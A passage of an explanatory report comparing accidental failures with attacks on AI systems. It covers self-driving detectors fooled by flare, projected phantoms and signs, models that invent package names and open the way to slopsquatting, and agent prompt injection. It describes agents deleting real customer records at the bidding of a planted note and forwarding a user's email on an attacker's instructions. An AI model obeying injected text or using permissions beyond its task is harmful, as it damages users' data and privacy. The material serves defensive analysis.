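This case meets the first two of the three tests for a shared weakness as well as the csh bug does. The accident and the attack can have the same trigger, down to the model of light on the roof, and in both, flare alters the colours, which lowers the score. However, an attacker can try all 14 patterns beforehand and choose the worst one and a dark road, while an ambulance crew uses whatever pattern the ambulance has, in daylight as well as at night.

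In the accidental case, the emergency vehicle is both the source of the flashing lights and the thing the car hits. An attacker who uses flashing lights also has to find an obstacle or put one in the road, because there is nothing important for the detector to miss in an empty lane.

For the third test, Feldman and colleagues built a repair named Caracetamol. Each frame goes through a denoising network trained to remove the flare, then to a copy of the detector with extra training on pictures of emergency lights. The original detector still receives the untouched frame, and a final step merges the two sets of detections to keep everything the original detector finds.

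The team had few pictures of emergency lights at night, so they added artificial ones to about 27,500 night-time street scenes. In one version of this training set, they put the lights in random places to imitate an attacker who hides a siren in a tree or on the ground. From the start, they meant the repair to cover both accidental failures and deliberate attacks.

They tested it on real videos of emergency vehicles from YouTube. The table compares the original detectors with retrained ones that receive denoised frames.

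| Detector | Average confidence | Lowest confidence | Share of detections above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 → 0.71 | 0.18 → 0.59 | 51% → 100% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.21 → 0.45 | 71% → 95% |
| SSD | 0.49 → 0.56 | 0.20 → 0.23 | 47% → 56% |

For Faster R-CNN, the extra training produced nearly all of the improvement and reached 0.80 without the denoiser. YOLOv3 needed both steps, since the denoiser alone gave 0.48 and the training alone 0.54. The gain for YOLOv3 also depends on the confidence threshold a carmaker sets. The share of its detections with confidence above 0.8 fell from 24 to 7 per cent, so with a strict threshold the repaired detector would miss more cars than the original, and the car would depend on running both.

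Four existing flare-removal methods made photographs look better to people but lowered the average confidence of Faster R-CNN, an object detector, from 0.63 to between 0.44 and 0.59. Three of them also took at least 40 milliseconds per frame, which is too slow for a camera that records 30 or more frames a second. Caracetamol's denoiser takes about 5 milliseconds.

These results are evidence about accidental failures, because the YouTube videos show ordinary emergency vehicles. The paper's only argument about attackers is that nobody can add subtle adversarial changes to an emergency light. That seems too hasty, because someone who owns the lights can openly change their colour, rhythm, brightness and position, and can look for the combination that the repaired detector handles worst. The extra training probably helps against both accidents and attacks, but how much it helps against an attacker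 who adapts is unknown.

### Pictures of signs

Besides missing real objects because of flare, a detector can report objects that aren't there. Some of the PaniCar researchers had studied this earlier in *Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020), which uses "phantom" for a flat image from a projector or screen that a driver-assistance system treats as a real object. In the experiments, a Tesla Model X braked for an image of a pedestrian projected onto the road, and a projected road sign caused false notifications from a Mobileye 630, a camera system that warns the driver.

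In their best-known demonstration, the researchers inserted a stop sign into an advertisement on a screen for a fraction of a second, and the Tesla stopped in the middle of the road. The screen was a 42-inch television on a campus road, standing in for a digital billboard that an attacker might hack over the internet. The project's web page lists the sign's duration as 125 milliseconds. TechSpot's *Researchers show how hacked billboards could force Tesla's autopilot into a collision* gives 420 milliseconds for the Tesla and 125 for the Mobileye, so the figure on the project's page may be the Mobileye's. A driver could easily miss a sign shown for either length of time.

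The attack needs no knowledge of the detector's weights and, by the researchers' estimate, only a few hundred dollars of equipment.

The same mistake also happens without an attacker. Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder* describes how Andy Weedman's Model 3 kept braking hard near a billboard that used a picture of a stop sign to remind drivers to stop for school buses. Futurism adds that this happened on the same stretch of road reliably enough for Weedman to film it. Other owners reported trouble with Burger King signs, and one car mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light, according to Business Insider's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* (2021).

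One case involving Burger King is hard to classify as accidental or deliberate. The Next Web's *Burger King is exposing a Tesla Autopilot bug* (2020) reports that the company built a burger giveaway around a Tesla that had apparently slowed down for one of its signs. Any confusion the sign caused was accidental at first. Once a company advertises the mistake and customers drive past to see it, someone is causing the failure on purpose, though hardly to hurt anyone.

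The phantom and the billboard both fool the car partly because developers trained its detector to recognise stop signs, but not to distinguish a stop sign from a picture of one. Nassi and colleagues say that phantoms are "definitely not bugs" of the kind that a programmer can patch with an extra "if" statement, which makes them different from the csh bug. Unlike Weedman's billboard, which was there all day, the phantom also exploits the fact that the car reacts to something it has seen only for an instant.

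Only some repairs would therefore work against both the phantom and the billboard. Ignoring any sign visible for less than a second would defeat the phantom, but the car would still brake for the billboard. Nassi and colleagues proposed GhostBusters, in which four small networks judge an object by its light, surface, depth and context. It reached a true-positive rate of 99.4 per cent with no false positives in their tests. The context check should also help with printed billboards, because a stop sign surrounded by advertising is suspicious however long it stays there. Caracetamol would not help in either case, because it keeps everything the original detector reports.

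### Stopping when unsure

The Tesla braked even though its radar and ultrasonic sensors could not have detected a flat image as an obstacle. Nassi and colleagues believe this was probably because of a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the car brakes if the camera alone detects an obstacle.

Such a policy makes sense for accidents. Let p be the probability that the object is real, M the cost of ignoring a real object and S the cost of stopping for nothing. Braking is the cheaper choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)S, which means when

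p > S/(S + M).

If ignoring a real pedestrian is 99 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car should brake whenever there is at least a 1 per cent chance that the pedestrian is real.

This low threshold helps an attacker, because the phantom doesn't have to look convincing as long as the software can't rule it out. The attacker can also raise S by choosing a fast road and a moment when a lorry is close behind, so that a needless stop can kill someone.

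A robotaxi that stops may stay where it is because it has no driver to overrule it. In July 2023, the San Francisco protest group Safe Street Rebel showed that anyone could stop a Waymo or Cruise robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its hood. The car turned on its hazard lights and stayed put until someone removed the cone. The group opposed the spread of robotaxis in the city and published the method in a video so that others could copy it.

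An accidental failure stopped many more cars at once in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo cars stopped at dark junctions and blocked traffic. Their software can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends remote staff a request for confirmation. The power cut produced so many requests that the staff fell behind.

A power cut and a cone on the hood have little in common as triggers, although a falling branch might have the same effect as the cone. The mechanisms are similar only in that the software can't establish that it is safe to move, so the car waits for a person. The remedies differ. More remote staff, or fewer requests to them, would have shortened the jam during the power cut, but remote staff can't lift a cone off a hood. If Waymo taught its cars to ignore objects on the hood, a car might drive off with a child sitting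 there.

By the definition used here, a safe stop is a weakness, and the failure is a loss of availability. Engineers accept it because the alternative is a loss of integrity, in which the car drives on and may hit someone. Designers make the same trade-off with the smoothed classifiers that give no answer when a vote is close. A stopped car can still do harm, such as by blocking an ambulance, so it matters where the car stops and how soon someone can get it moving again.

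### Cones on the road

In 2023 a single cone was enough to stop a Waymo car. In 2026 the company's cars drove past whole rows of them.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into construction zones in April, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking off closed lanes on 18 May. A passenger that month wrote that one car "blasted through cones" and swerved around huge trucks (SFist, 2026). Waymo replied that its cars safely navigate construction zones more than 10,000 times a day.

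According to the recall, which covered 3,871 cars, the software may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In June Waymo installed new software meant to improve recognition, change the priorities and slow the car down whenever it might be in such a zone.

The problem returned in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three cars entered one construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, and that the next day a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November. In KQED's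 *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a state spokesperson said the incidents followed earlier "corrective actions". Waymo reported no collisions or injuries and stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too. It then recalled all 4,488 of its cars, and by the end of November its only remedy was keeping them off freeways.

These failures are rare relative to the number of construction zones. If the figure of 10,000 a day still held in the autumn, Waymo's cars passed about 400,000 zones in the 40 days to 9 November and got 11 wrong, or about 1 in 36,000. The rate on freeways must be higher if the 10,000 includes city streets. But the failures also came in clusters, and three cars entered the same closure on one day. Every car runs much the same software, so a layout of cones that defeats one is likely to defeat the next. Somebody who copied the layout could expect to defeat far more than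 1 car in 36,000.

None of these accounts suggests that anyone caused the failure deliberately. The trigger would be easy to copy, though, and a deliberate failure would presumably work by the same mechanism. On the third test, the June software did not fix even the accidental failure. Keeping the cars off freeways prevents both kinds of failure, but it also ends the freeway service.

Better detectors alone would not solve the problem, because in several of Waymo's recalls the car had detected the hazard. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that detected flooded lanes on faster roads and slowed down, but did not always stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights but started moving again too early. That report also mentions features that keep Waymo's cars from holding up priority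 vehicles, so a rule against blocking the road may have overridden the rule about buses. A company that makes its cars less likely to stop, in response to protesters or traffic jams, risks more failures of this kind.

A software update in late 2025 was meant to fix the school-bus problem. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA is now looking into whether it worked, since most of the known violations came after it. The same article describes a second recall in November, over hand signals, for which Waymo finished the update on 6 November. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions at a junction, then something blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. This failure was an accident, but the question of whose directions a car should follow matters more for attacks.

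### Words on signs

Some researchers hope that vision-language models, which take in pictures and text together, will cope better with rare situations such as an unusual construction site. These models can read an unfamiliar sign and work out what to do, but the same ability means an attacker could mislead them by putting up a sign.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested a form of prompt injection on drones and cars. Prompt injection, better known from software agents, uses planted text to override the user's instructions. Here the text is on a physical sign. The attacker can't touch the vehicle or see the model's weights, but knows the task and the model's standing instructions and can test signs on the model beforehand.

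Simply holding up a sign often fails. DriveLM, a research driving system that used GPT-4o in this test, correctly stopped for pedestrians at a crossing despite signs reading "Go Onward" and "Proceed". When researchers changed the colours of the "Proceed" sign, DriveLM drove on. CHAI automates the search for such changes, trying out wordings, colours, fonts, sizes and positions to find one sign that works across many pictures of the scene. It succeeded in up to 81.8 per cent of cases with DriveLM, 72.8 per cent with a drone choosing where to land and 95.5 per cent with an aerial object-tracking system. On a small real vehicle, the success rate was over 87 per cent. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked.

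The failed signs matter for the first test because, if plain black-and-white wording often has no effect, an innocent sign with the same words is less likely to cause the failure by chance. The signs that CHAI finds are closer to the adversarial examples of image classifiers, since both come from a search that wouldn't happen by accident. Accidents could still happen, because a model that acts on written instructions could follow ones that aren't meant for it.

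In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) study how a car's AI decides whether to follow a sign. They imagine a "TURN RIGHT" sign in three situations. In the first, it directs cars around a roadblock, and the car should follow it. In the second, it belongs to a car park and is irrelevant to the journey. In the third, an attacker has put it up to send the car off a cliff. The second case is an accident and the third is an attack, but the words on the sign and the model's error are the same in both. Chang and colleagues therefore classify a sign by what would happen if the car followed it, whatever the intent of the person who put it up.

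Researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on tasks such as editing pictures and handling objects in a kitchen. The models read the signs well but often made little use of them when planning. Those with a better grasp of space tended to follow misleading signs more readily than helpful safety notices. Six existing defences made the models ignore too many helpful signs. A car that ignores all text around it is safe from CHAI, but it will also ignore real "Do Not Enter" signs.

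The paper's own defence separates reading signs from deciding whether to act on them, and uses further models to assess whether a sign is reliable in its context. It kept more than 95 per cent of the helpful signs and let through about 3 per cent of the misleading ones. Because it checks whether a sign is relevant, not who put it there, it should work for the stray parking sign as well as the planted one, so a single repair seems to address both accidents and attacks here. At that 3 per cent rate, an attacker would still have an even chance of finding a sign that works after about 23 independent tries.

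## How does a coding model's recurring mistake become an opening for attackers?

A coding model is a language model that writes computer programs from requests in ordinary language. It sometimes tells the programmer to install software that doesn't exist. This is a hallucination, meaning plausible output that refers to something false or non-existent. It happens without any attack on the model, but an attacker who can predict the name of the missing software can create malicious software with that name.

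### From a failed install to malware

Programmers use packages, which are bundles of ready-made code for jobs such as reading spreadsheets or drawing charts. Most Python packages are on a public registry named PyPI, and most JavaScript packages are on one named npm. Each package has a unique name. When a programmer types "pip install" and a name, the computer downloads the package with that name from PyPI and installs it, along with any other packages it needs.

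Anyone with an email address can upload a package, and neither registry reviews first uploads. A package can run its own code during installation or as soon as a program loads it, so a malicious one can steal passwords or files.

Suppose a model answers a question about maps with an install command for a package that nobody has written. PyPI has no package by that name, so the installation fails and the programmer loses a few minutes. But if an attacker has already registered the name, the same command succeeds and runs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting, after typosquatting, the older trick of registering misspelt names of popular packages.

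The accident and the attack both start with an innocent user's ordinary request, and the model makes the same mistake in each. The attacker doesn't send anything to the victim's model, and only needs to use the same public model beforehand and write down the package names it invents. The attack does much more harm than the accident, because an invented name does little damage until someone registers it. By contrast, a car that misses a parked fire engine can kill someone even without an attacker.

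### Names that come back

An attacker needs mistakes that recur, preferably for many users and in several models. If a model invents a package name once and never again, it won't lead anyone to install the malicious package that the attacker publishes under that name.

The baseline measurements come from *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024). The team had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. About half of the requests were real questions from Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. The team collected the install commands in the answers, asked each model which other packages the code needed, and compared the names with lists of all packages on PyPI and npm.

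The models named packages 2.23 million times, and 19.7 per cent of these references were to packages that didn't exist. The rate was 5.2 per cent for the commercial models, all versions of GPT, and 21.7 per cent for the open ones. Install commands appeared in only 7 per cent of the output, so most of the names came from answers to the follow-up questions. A programmer whose new code fails because of a missing package might well ask the same questions.

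The team took 500 requests that had produced an invented name and gave each to the model ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43 per cent of cases and never in 39 per cent. The model therefore repeats many invented names reliably, but many others are one-off errors that are no use to an attacker.

Making the model's choice of words less random doesn't easily remove these habits. When Spracklen and colleagues tried several settings that rule out improbable words, the rate of invented names rose slightly. The wrong name is often the model's most probable answer, so asking several times and keeping the most common reply wouldn't help either.

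Of the distinct invented names, 81 per cent were each unique to one of the models tested, which suggests that an attacker would have to study each model separately.

### Five models from 2025 and 2026

In April 2026, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the study and found more overlap. It put the same requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, and collected 199,840 answers. Depending on the model, 3.6 to 5.0 per cent of package mentions were invented, and 2.2 to 3.4 per cent of answers contained at least one invented package. The best of the newer models did about as well as the best model in the earlier study. DeepSeek, the only open model of the five, was no longer worse than the commercial models.

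These figures come from the fourth version of the paper, which corrects the earlier ones. Some Python packages, such as OpenCV, are installed under one name ("opencv-python") and loaded in a program under another ("cv2"). Earlier versions counted many correct uses of such names as inventions. For the new version, Churilov checked every name against the live registries in November, twice and by two methods, and counted a name as invented only if no package had it when the model produced it. The corrections lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

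All five models invented 104 of the same names. These make up less than 5 per cent of the 2,282 distinct invented names, but by Churilov's counts they account for about 42 per cent of all mentions of invented packages. Both studies can therefore be right about overlap, because most distinct names come from only one model but a few shared names recur often.

On average, each shared name appeared about once in 7,700 answers. A million similar requests would produce such a name about 130 times, and the attacker has to register it only once. Uploading packages is free, and Churilov estimates that a survey of this size costs about $1,160 in fees to the AI companies.

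Churilov suggests two reasons why different companies' models produce the same wrong name. The models learn from the same tutorials and forum posts, which often refer to a package by an informal name or by the name it has inside a program. They also extend naming conventions too far, using a pattern that fits many real packages to produce the name of one that doesn't exist. Similarly, image classifiers trained on similar data often misclassify the same adversarial examples. If the shared data is the cause, one company retraining its own model won't remove the weakness from the others.

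Attackers cannot register some of the 104 names. Four belong to a section of npm that only one organization can use. PyPI's security team reported that, under its rules, only 41 of the names on Churilov's earlier, longer list were open to registration.

### Who registers the names?

Of the 2,282 invented names, 25 were registered within about six months. One package contained malware, and npm removed it. Two were empty, and the publisher of one described it as a reservation. Churilov did not inspect the other 22. Researchers and defenders also register such names to stop attackers from using them, so a registration is not necessarily an attack.

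The models also suggested at least 23 names whose packages the registries had already removed as malware. Of these, 13 were on npm, which had replaced the packages with harmless placeholders. Socket, a security company that reviewed Churilov's list, judged that attackers could not use a name with such a placeholder. The other ten were on PyPI, where the packages were removed without a placeholder.

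An accident also let Churilov test whether publishing a list of invented names helps attackers. He sent his list in confidence to PyPI and Socket on 29 April 2026, and the next day uploaded it by mistake to a public archive, where it stayed until 7 November. He then compared the published names with invented names that had never been public.

Published and unpublished names had been registered at about the same rate, 1 of 104 and 24 of 2,178. The main comparison matched published names with similar unpublished ones that four of the five models had invented. In this comparison, none of the 87 published names had been registered, compared with 2 of the 101 unpublished ones. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from a registration rate 6.9 percentage points lower for published names to one 2.5 points higher.

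This rules out a rush to register the published names, but not a smaller increase. Publication could have tripled the rate from 1 to 3 per cent, which would still be inside that interval. Churilov calculated that the study could reliably detect only a rise from 1 per cent to about 10.5 per cent or more. Few people may have seen the list, since the archive recorded 20 downloads, and PyPI's rules probably stopped people from registering many of the names on it. A widely shared list of names that anyone could register might have a very different effect.

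### How often does it happen in practice?

How often models invent package names depends heavily on what people ask. In Churilov's data, requests that a language model had written from package descriptions produced invented names about twice as often as real Stack Overflow questions did. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, found almost none when they gave six models realistic programming tasks. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested a small open model and found rates of 0 to 10 per cent on routine work, but 40 to 73 per cent on requests designed to make it invent names, such as ones that mention a made-up package. People who ask about obscure or very new software are probably at much greater risk than those who want help with a spreadsheet.

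There is good evidence that programmers will install a package whose name a model invented. Spracklen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a researcher published a harmless package under such a name, and other people downloaded it and built it into their software. Coding models also kept producing the name "react-codeshift", a blend of two real package names, and in January 2026 Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security registered it. 張 (2026) reports in *幽靈依賴* that 237 GitHub repositories downloaded the package within weeks. GitHub is a site for storing and sharing code, so the figure may count projects that refer to the package rather than computers that ran it.

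*Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) describes a campaign in which attackers uploaded nearly 800 malicious packages to npm between 4 and 6 August 2026, using the sort of names that models invent. The packages delivered one program for controlling the victim's computer and another for stealing data. But the figure counts only uploads, and a name may never appear in a model's answers even if it sounds like one a model would invent.

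Confirmed victims are much harder to find. In the closest case, an engineer at the software firm Softjourn nearly installed a malicious package whose name a coding agent had invented. Churchill (2026) reports in *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* that the company requires staff to check such packages by hand, and that the engineer stopped after seeing that the project was only a few days old and had almost no downloads. This account is second-hand and comes from another company's blog. An infected company might not know that a model's mistake was the cause, because an install command looks the same whether a person or a model came up with the package name. The number of victims could therefore be close to zero or fairly large.

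### Misheard names

Attackers could exploit recurring mistakes in speech recognition well before coding models were common. Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, lets outside developers publish "skills", apps that users open by saying a name. In *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa*, Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2018) played Alexa 11,460 recordings of single words by 60 American speakers, 50 times each. Alexa transcribed 68.9 per cent correctly. Most of the errors had no obvious pattern, but Alexa got 24 of the 188 words wrong more than half the time, usually in the same way. For instance, it transcribed "coal" as "call".

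An attacker can register a skill under the name Alexa hears by mistake. Kumar and colleagues used half of the speakers to find 27 pairs of words that Alexa confuses, built a skill for each word, and tested the pairs on the other speakers. They did this in a private test environment, so no customers were at risk. In 25 of the 27 pairs, a request for the intended skill opened the attacker's skill at least once, and with "coal" and "call" it did so every time.

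Amazon's store already had accidental cases of skills with easily confused names. "Phish Geek" offered facts about the rock band Phish, and "Fish Geek" offered facts about fish. One disappointed user wrote that the band's skill "tells you things like 'Some fish have fangs!'" The team found no clear evidence that anyone had chosen such a name on purpose. But a user who gets the wrong skill can't tell an accidental mix-up from an attack until the skill does something harmful, such as asking for a bank password.

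Alexa's errors also differed between groups of speakers, which made targeted attacks possible. A request for "rip" opened a skill named "rap" 98 per cent of the time for women and 67 per cent of the time for all speakers. A company might record this difference as a fairness problem, but an attacker could also use it to reach mostly women.

Amazon could deal with both the accident and the attack by refusing new skills whose names sound like existing ones, as Kumar and colleagues recommend. A similar check is harder for package registries, because an invented name may not resemble any real package. Nearly half of the distinct invented Python names in the 2024 study were at least six single-character changes away from the closest real name. The names that all five of Churilov's models invented are easier to catch, since 54 of the 104 differ from an existing package's name by a single character.

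The same problem affects "skills", which are sets of instructions that some AI agents can install for particular tasks. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) reports that agents recommend non-existent skills and repeat some of the names in up to 7.8 out of 10 attempts. An attacker who registered the 500 most common of these names would cover 57 per cent of the invented recommendations in one of its experiments.

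Models also invent web addresses. The address of a project on GitHub includes its owner's user name, which people often leave out when they ask for the project. In tests for *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026), models made up the owner for 92 per cent of recent popular projects, and some of the resulting addresses were free for anyone to claim. The rate may be much lower for older projects, because many of the recent ones probably appeared after the models were trained.

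### Why looking up the name isn't enough

The most obvious fix, looking up each name in the registry before installing the package, doesn't stop the attack. Once an attacker has registered the name, both the lookup and the installation succeed. The lookup only catches unregistered names, which would have failed to install anyway. It can still save a programmer some time, since a coding tool can ask the model for another answer when a name doesn't exist.

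A model can also recommend a package that exists but is the wrong one. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) looked up four names from a list of packages that models had supposedly invented and found all of them on PyPI. One was "tabula", which a model may recommend for extracting tables from PDF files. The package that does this is "tabula-py", while "tabula" is an unrelated program for formatting text tables, last updated in 2012. Its author presumably meant no harm, but an attacker could exploit the same confusion with a malicious package.

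Such cases seem to be common. Raj and Sahu's detector flagged 179 package names as hallucinations, and half of them were already on PyPI. It flagged those existing packages mainly based on how many maintainers they listed and whether they linked to a GitHub page, so they include old or neglected packages as well as possible traps.

A stricter method prevents the model from writing an unlisted name. Language models write text one small piece, called a token, at a time. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that detects install commands and, while the model is writing the package name, blocks every token that can't lead to a name on an approved list. If the list contains "protobuf" but not "google-protobuf", the model can't complete the second name. In tests on five models, this cut the rate of invented names to zero and added at most 0.3 seconds per answer.

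That zero means only that every name was on the list. If the list is a current copy of PyPI, an attacker can get onto it by uploading a package. An older copy keeps out recent malicious packages but also recent legitimate ones, and a human-vetted list needs constant upkeep. Blocking tokens may also push the model from a nonexistent name to a real package that does something else, replacing a harmless failed install with a less obvious mistake.

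Other repairs make the model more likely to name the right package, which would help against both accidents and attacks. Spracklen and colleagues tried three on DeepSeek Coder, an open model that invented 16.1 per cent of its package names. Giving it descriptions of relevant real packages lowered the rate to 12.2 per cent, and having it check its own answers lowered it to 13.0 per cent. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of data, lowered it to 2.7 per cent when that data contained only valid names. But the fine-tuned model solved only 25.3 per cent of a standard set of programming problems, down from 51.4 per cent.

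Attackers can exploit this kind of training if it relies on the registry to tell valid names from invented ones. If an attacker registers an invented name early enough, it gets labelled as valid, and the training teaches the model to keep recommending it. Churilov's figures suggest that this would be rare so far, since only about 1 per cent of the names were registered within six months.

A careful check of a package covers more than whether it exists. Hillah and colleagues also consider its age, its number of releases and whether it names an author. When six models were given 100 requests about obscure or invented libraries, these extra checks produced ten warnings that a simple lookup missed. All ten concerned the same two packages, which the team did not claim were malicious. A beginner's legitimate first package can look suspicious by these measures. Patient attackers can also get around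 them by making a malicious package look respectable. 張 describes a campaign by the Lazarus Group, hackers linked to North Korea, that released clean versions of its packages before adding malware. One of the packages had over 10,000 downloads before anyone flagged it.

Registries can also block the names that models invent most often, as PyPI already does for some with its list of prohibited names. This stops the attack even when programmers don't check the model's recommendations, but the model will still recommend packages that don't exist, and trying to install them will fail.

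## Why do AI agents do damage both with and without an attacker?

A coding model that suggests an install command leaves the programmer to run it, but an agent can run the command itself. An agent also has tools such as email, a browser or a database, so a mistake that would only have produced a wrong answer in a chat can delete files or send money.

Much of the damage that agents do involves two weaknesses. An agent's instructions and the material it works on arrive in the same stream of text, so it can mistake a passage in a document for a command. Agents also often hold more permissions than their tasks need, which makes any error more harmful. Attackers can exploit both weaknesses, which also cause accidents.

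Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Sapien* how an agent works in a loop. A control program, called the harness, gives the language model its context, which includes the user's request and earlier tool calls with their results. The model replies with the next tool call or ends the task. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the context and sends the updated context back to the model. Some tools only fetch information, such as the text of an email, while others change something, such as a bank balance.

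An agent can go wrong on any pass through its loop. If 1 step in 1,000 goes wrong, independently of the others, a 20-step task has a 2 per cent chance of at least one bad step, and a 500-step task has a 39 per cent chance. Tiffany and colleagues note that longer tasks raise the risk of both attacks and accidents, because the agent reads more text from strangers and has more time to drift from its goal. However, an attacker can deliberately increase the number of bad steps by planting text where agents are likely to read it.

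### Deleting the wrong records

Suppose a shop has a database of 20,000 customer records. Its developers have added 300 made-up customers in a group labelled "test". Another group, labelled "tested", contains 4,000 real customers whose payment details have passed a check. An employee asks an agent to delete the test records.

In the accident, the agent lists the groups, takes both labels to mean test data, and deletes 4,300 records. In the attack, the agent would have understood the labels, but someone has signed up as a customer and typed a note into the comments box. They wrote that the "tested" group is left over from testing and that whoever is cleaning up should delete it too. The agent reads the note while looking through the records and deletes the group.

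| Step | Accident | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Employee's request | Delete the test records | Delete the test records |
| 2. What the agent reads | The labels "test" and "tested" | The same labels and the planted note |
| 3. Why the model picks both groups | It confuses the labels | It follows the note |
| 4. Tool call | Delete both groups | Delete both groups |
| 5. Database's check of the login | Passes | Passes |
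| 6. Damage | 4,000 real customers lost | 4,000 real customers lost |

The two runs are identical from the tool call onwards. The database logs the same command from the same login in both, so an investigator would need the agent's full context to find out whether anyone had planned the deletion.

Renaming the "tested" group "payment verified" would prevent the accident, but the attacker could write a different note. Hiding customers' comments from the agent would stop this attack, but the confusing label could still cause the accident. A login that can delete only from the "test" group would stop both, because it takes effect at step 5, which is the same in the accident and the attack. Asking the employee to confirm the deletion of 4,300 records might also stop both, if the employee reads the question and knows there should be about 300.

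The attack can still do much more damage than the accident. The agent's misreading led it to a group with a similar name, and most mistakes of this kind will stay close to the task. An attacker can plant a note that names any group and any tool. Even if the agent can also send email, a confusing label is very unlikely to make it send the customer list to a stranger, but an attacker could write a note telling it to do that. Unneeded permissions therefore matter more when there is an attacker, who can pick the most harmful action the permissions allow.

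### Text that the model takes for a command

The planted note is a prompt injection, like the signs that misled drones and cars. It works because the harness joins everything, including the user's instructions and the output of tools, into one text. Developers can mark which parts came from where and train a model to prioritize the user's instructions. But the model learns this priority from examples, like the rest of its behaviour, and may not apply it in an unfamiliar case.

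In the csh bug, too, a program treated part of a user's text as an instruction, and a simpler printing routine fixed it. Language models have no equivalent of that routine, because their instructions are in ordinary language and any sentence could be an instruction.

Harmless text can have the same effect as a planted note. Simon Willison's *Accidental prompt injection against RAG applications* (2024) describes a demonstration chatbot that someone built to answer questions from the documentation of Willison's software. When asked about the meaning of life, the chatbot introduced itself as a witty gerbil and compared life to finding the perfect combination of snacks.

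The chatbot used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a common method in which a program searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and gives the model both the passages and the question. The documentation had nothing on the meaning of life, but this kind of search always returns the most similar passages, however poor the match. The closest passage was from the release notes, where Willison had shown how to continue a conversation with a model. The first line of his example was an instruction to pretend to be a witty gerbil, and the chatbot followed it.

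Willison calls this an "accidental indirect prompt injection attack", but by the definitions used here it was an accident, since nobody intended it. An attacker could have planted the same sentence, and it would have worked the same way. A simple fix would be to return no passages when none matches the question well. That would have excluded the gerbil passage, but an attacker can write a passage that closely matches likely questions. To prevent both the accident and the attack, the developer would have to keep the model from acting on any instructions in the passages.

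A chatbot that is wrong about what it is is usually harmless, but an agent with tools might act on a similar mistake and do damage. Manuals often contain commands for resetting or deleting things, and emails often contain requests meant for somebody else. An agent that looks up how a database works could find a command for emptying it and run that command, even with no attacker involved.

Users often want an agent to follow instructions in a document, so banning this entirely would rule out too much useful work. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete the items on a to-do list. The agent has to follow the list without obeying everything else it reads, much as a car's AI has to follow some road signs and ignore others.

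Such a ban would also not protect an agent from false information. The note in the customer database contains both a command and a false statement that the "tested" group is left over from testing. A model that ignored the command might still believe the statement and delete the group to carry out the employee's request. A colleague could also make the same false statement by honest mistake. An agent needs some way to check what it reads, as well as a way to tell who is giving the orders.

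Researchers have shown that prompt injection works on many commercial products. Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* lists cases from just a few weeks involving Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub's official connector for AI agents and GitLab's Duo chatbot, along with more than a dozen earlier ones. Developers can warn a model not to obey planted instructions, but Willison doubts that the warning will work every time, because there are endless ways to phrase a malicious instruction. Since researchers reported these exploits, the list is evidence that the weakness is widespread, but not that criminals often use it.

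### More permissions than the task needs

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, calls the permissions problem "excessive agency". *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the vulnerability that lets an agent take damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". The common triggers it lists include accidents, such as a hallucination after a badly worded but innocent request, and attacks, such as prompt injection by a malicious user or through another agent that an attacker has taken over.

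OWASP gives three root causes. An agent has excessive functionality if its tools can do things the task doesn't require, for example if a tool chosen for reading documents can also delete them. It has excessive permissions if its login gives it too much access to other systems, for example by letting it change a database it only needs to read, or open every user's files when it works for a single user. It has excessive autonomy if it can take a high-impact action without anyone's approval.

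In OWASP's main example, an assistant summarises a user's incoming email, but the developer has connected it to the mailbox with a tool that can also send messages. An attacker sends the user an email with instructions for the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. The developer could prevent this with a tool that only reads mail, a login that only allows reading, or a rule that the user must press "send" on every message. Each of these would also stop the assistant from sending a half-finished reply to a client because it misunderstood a request.

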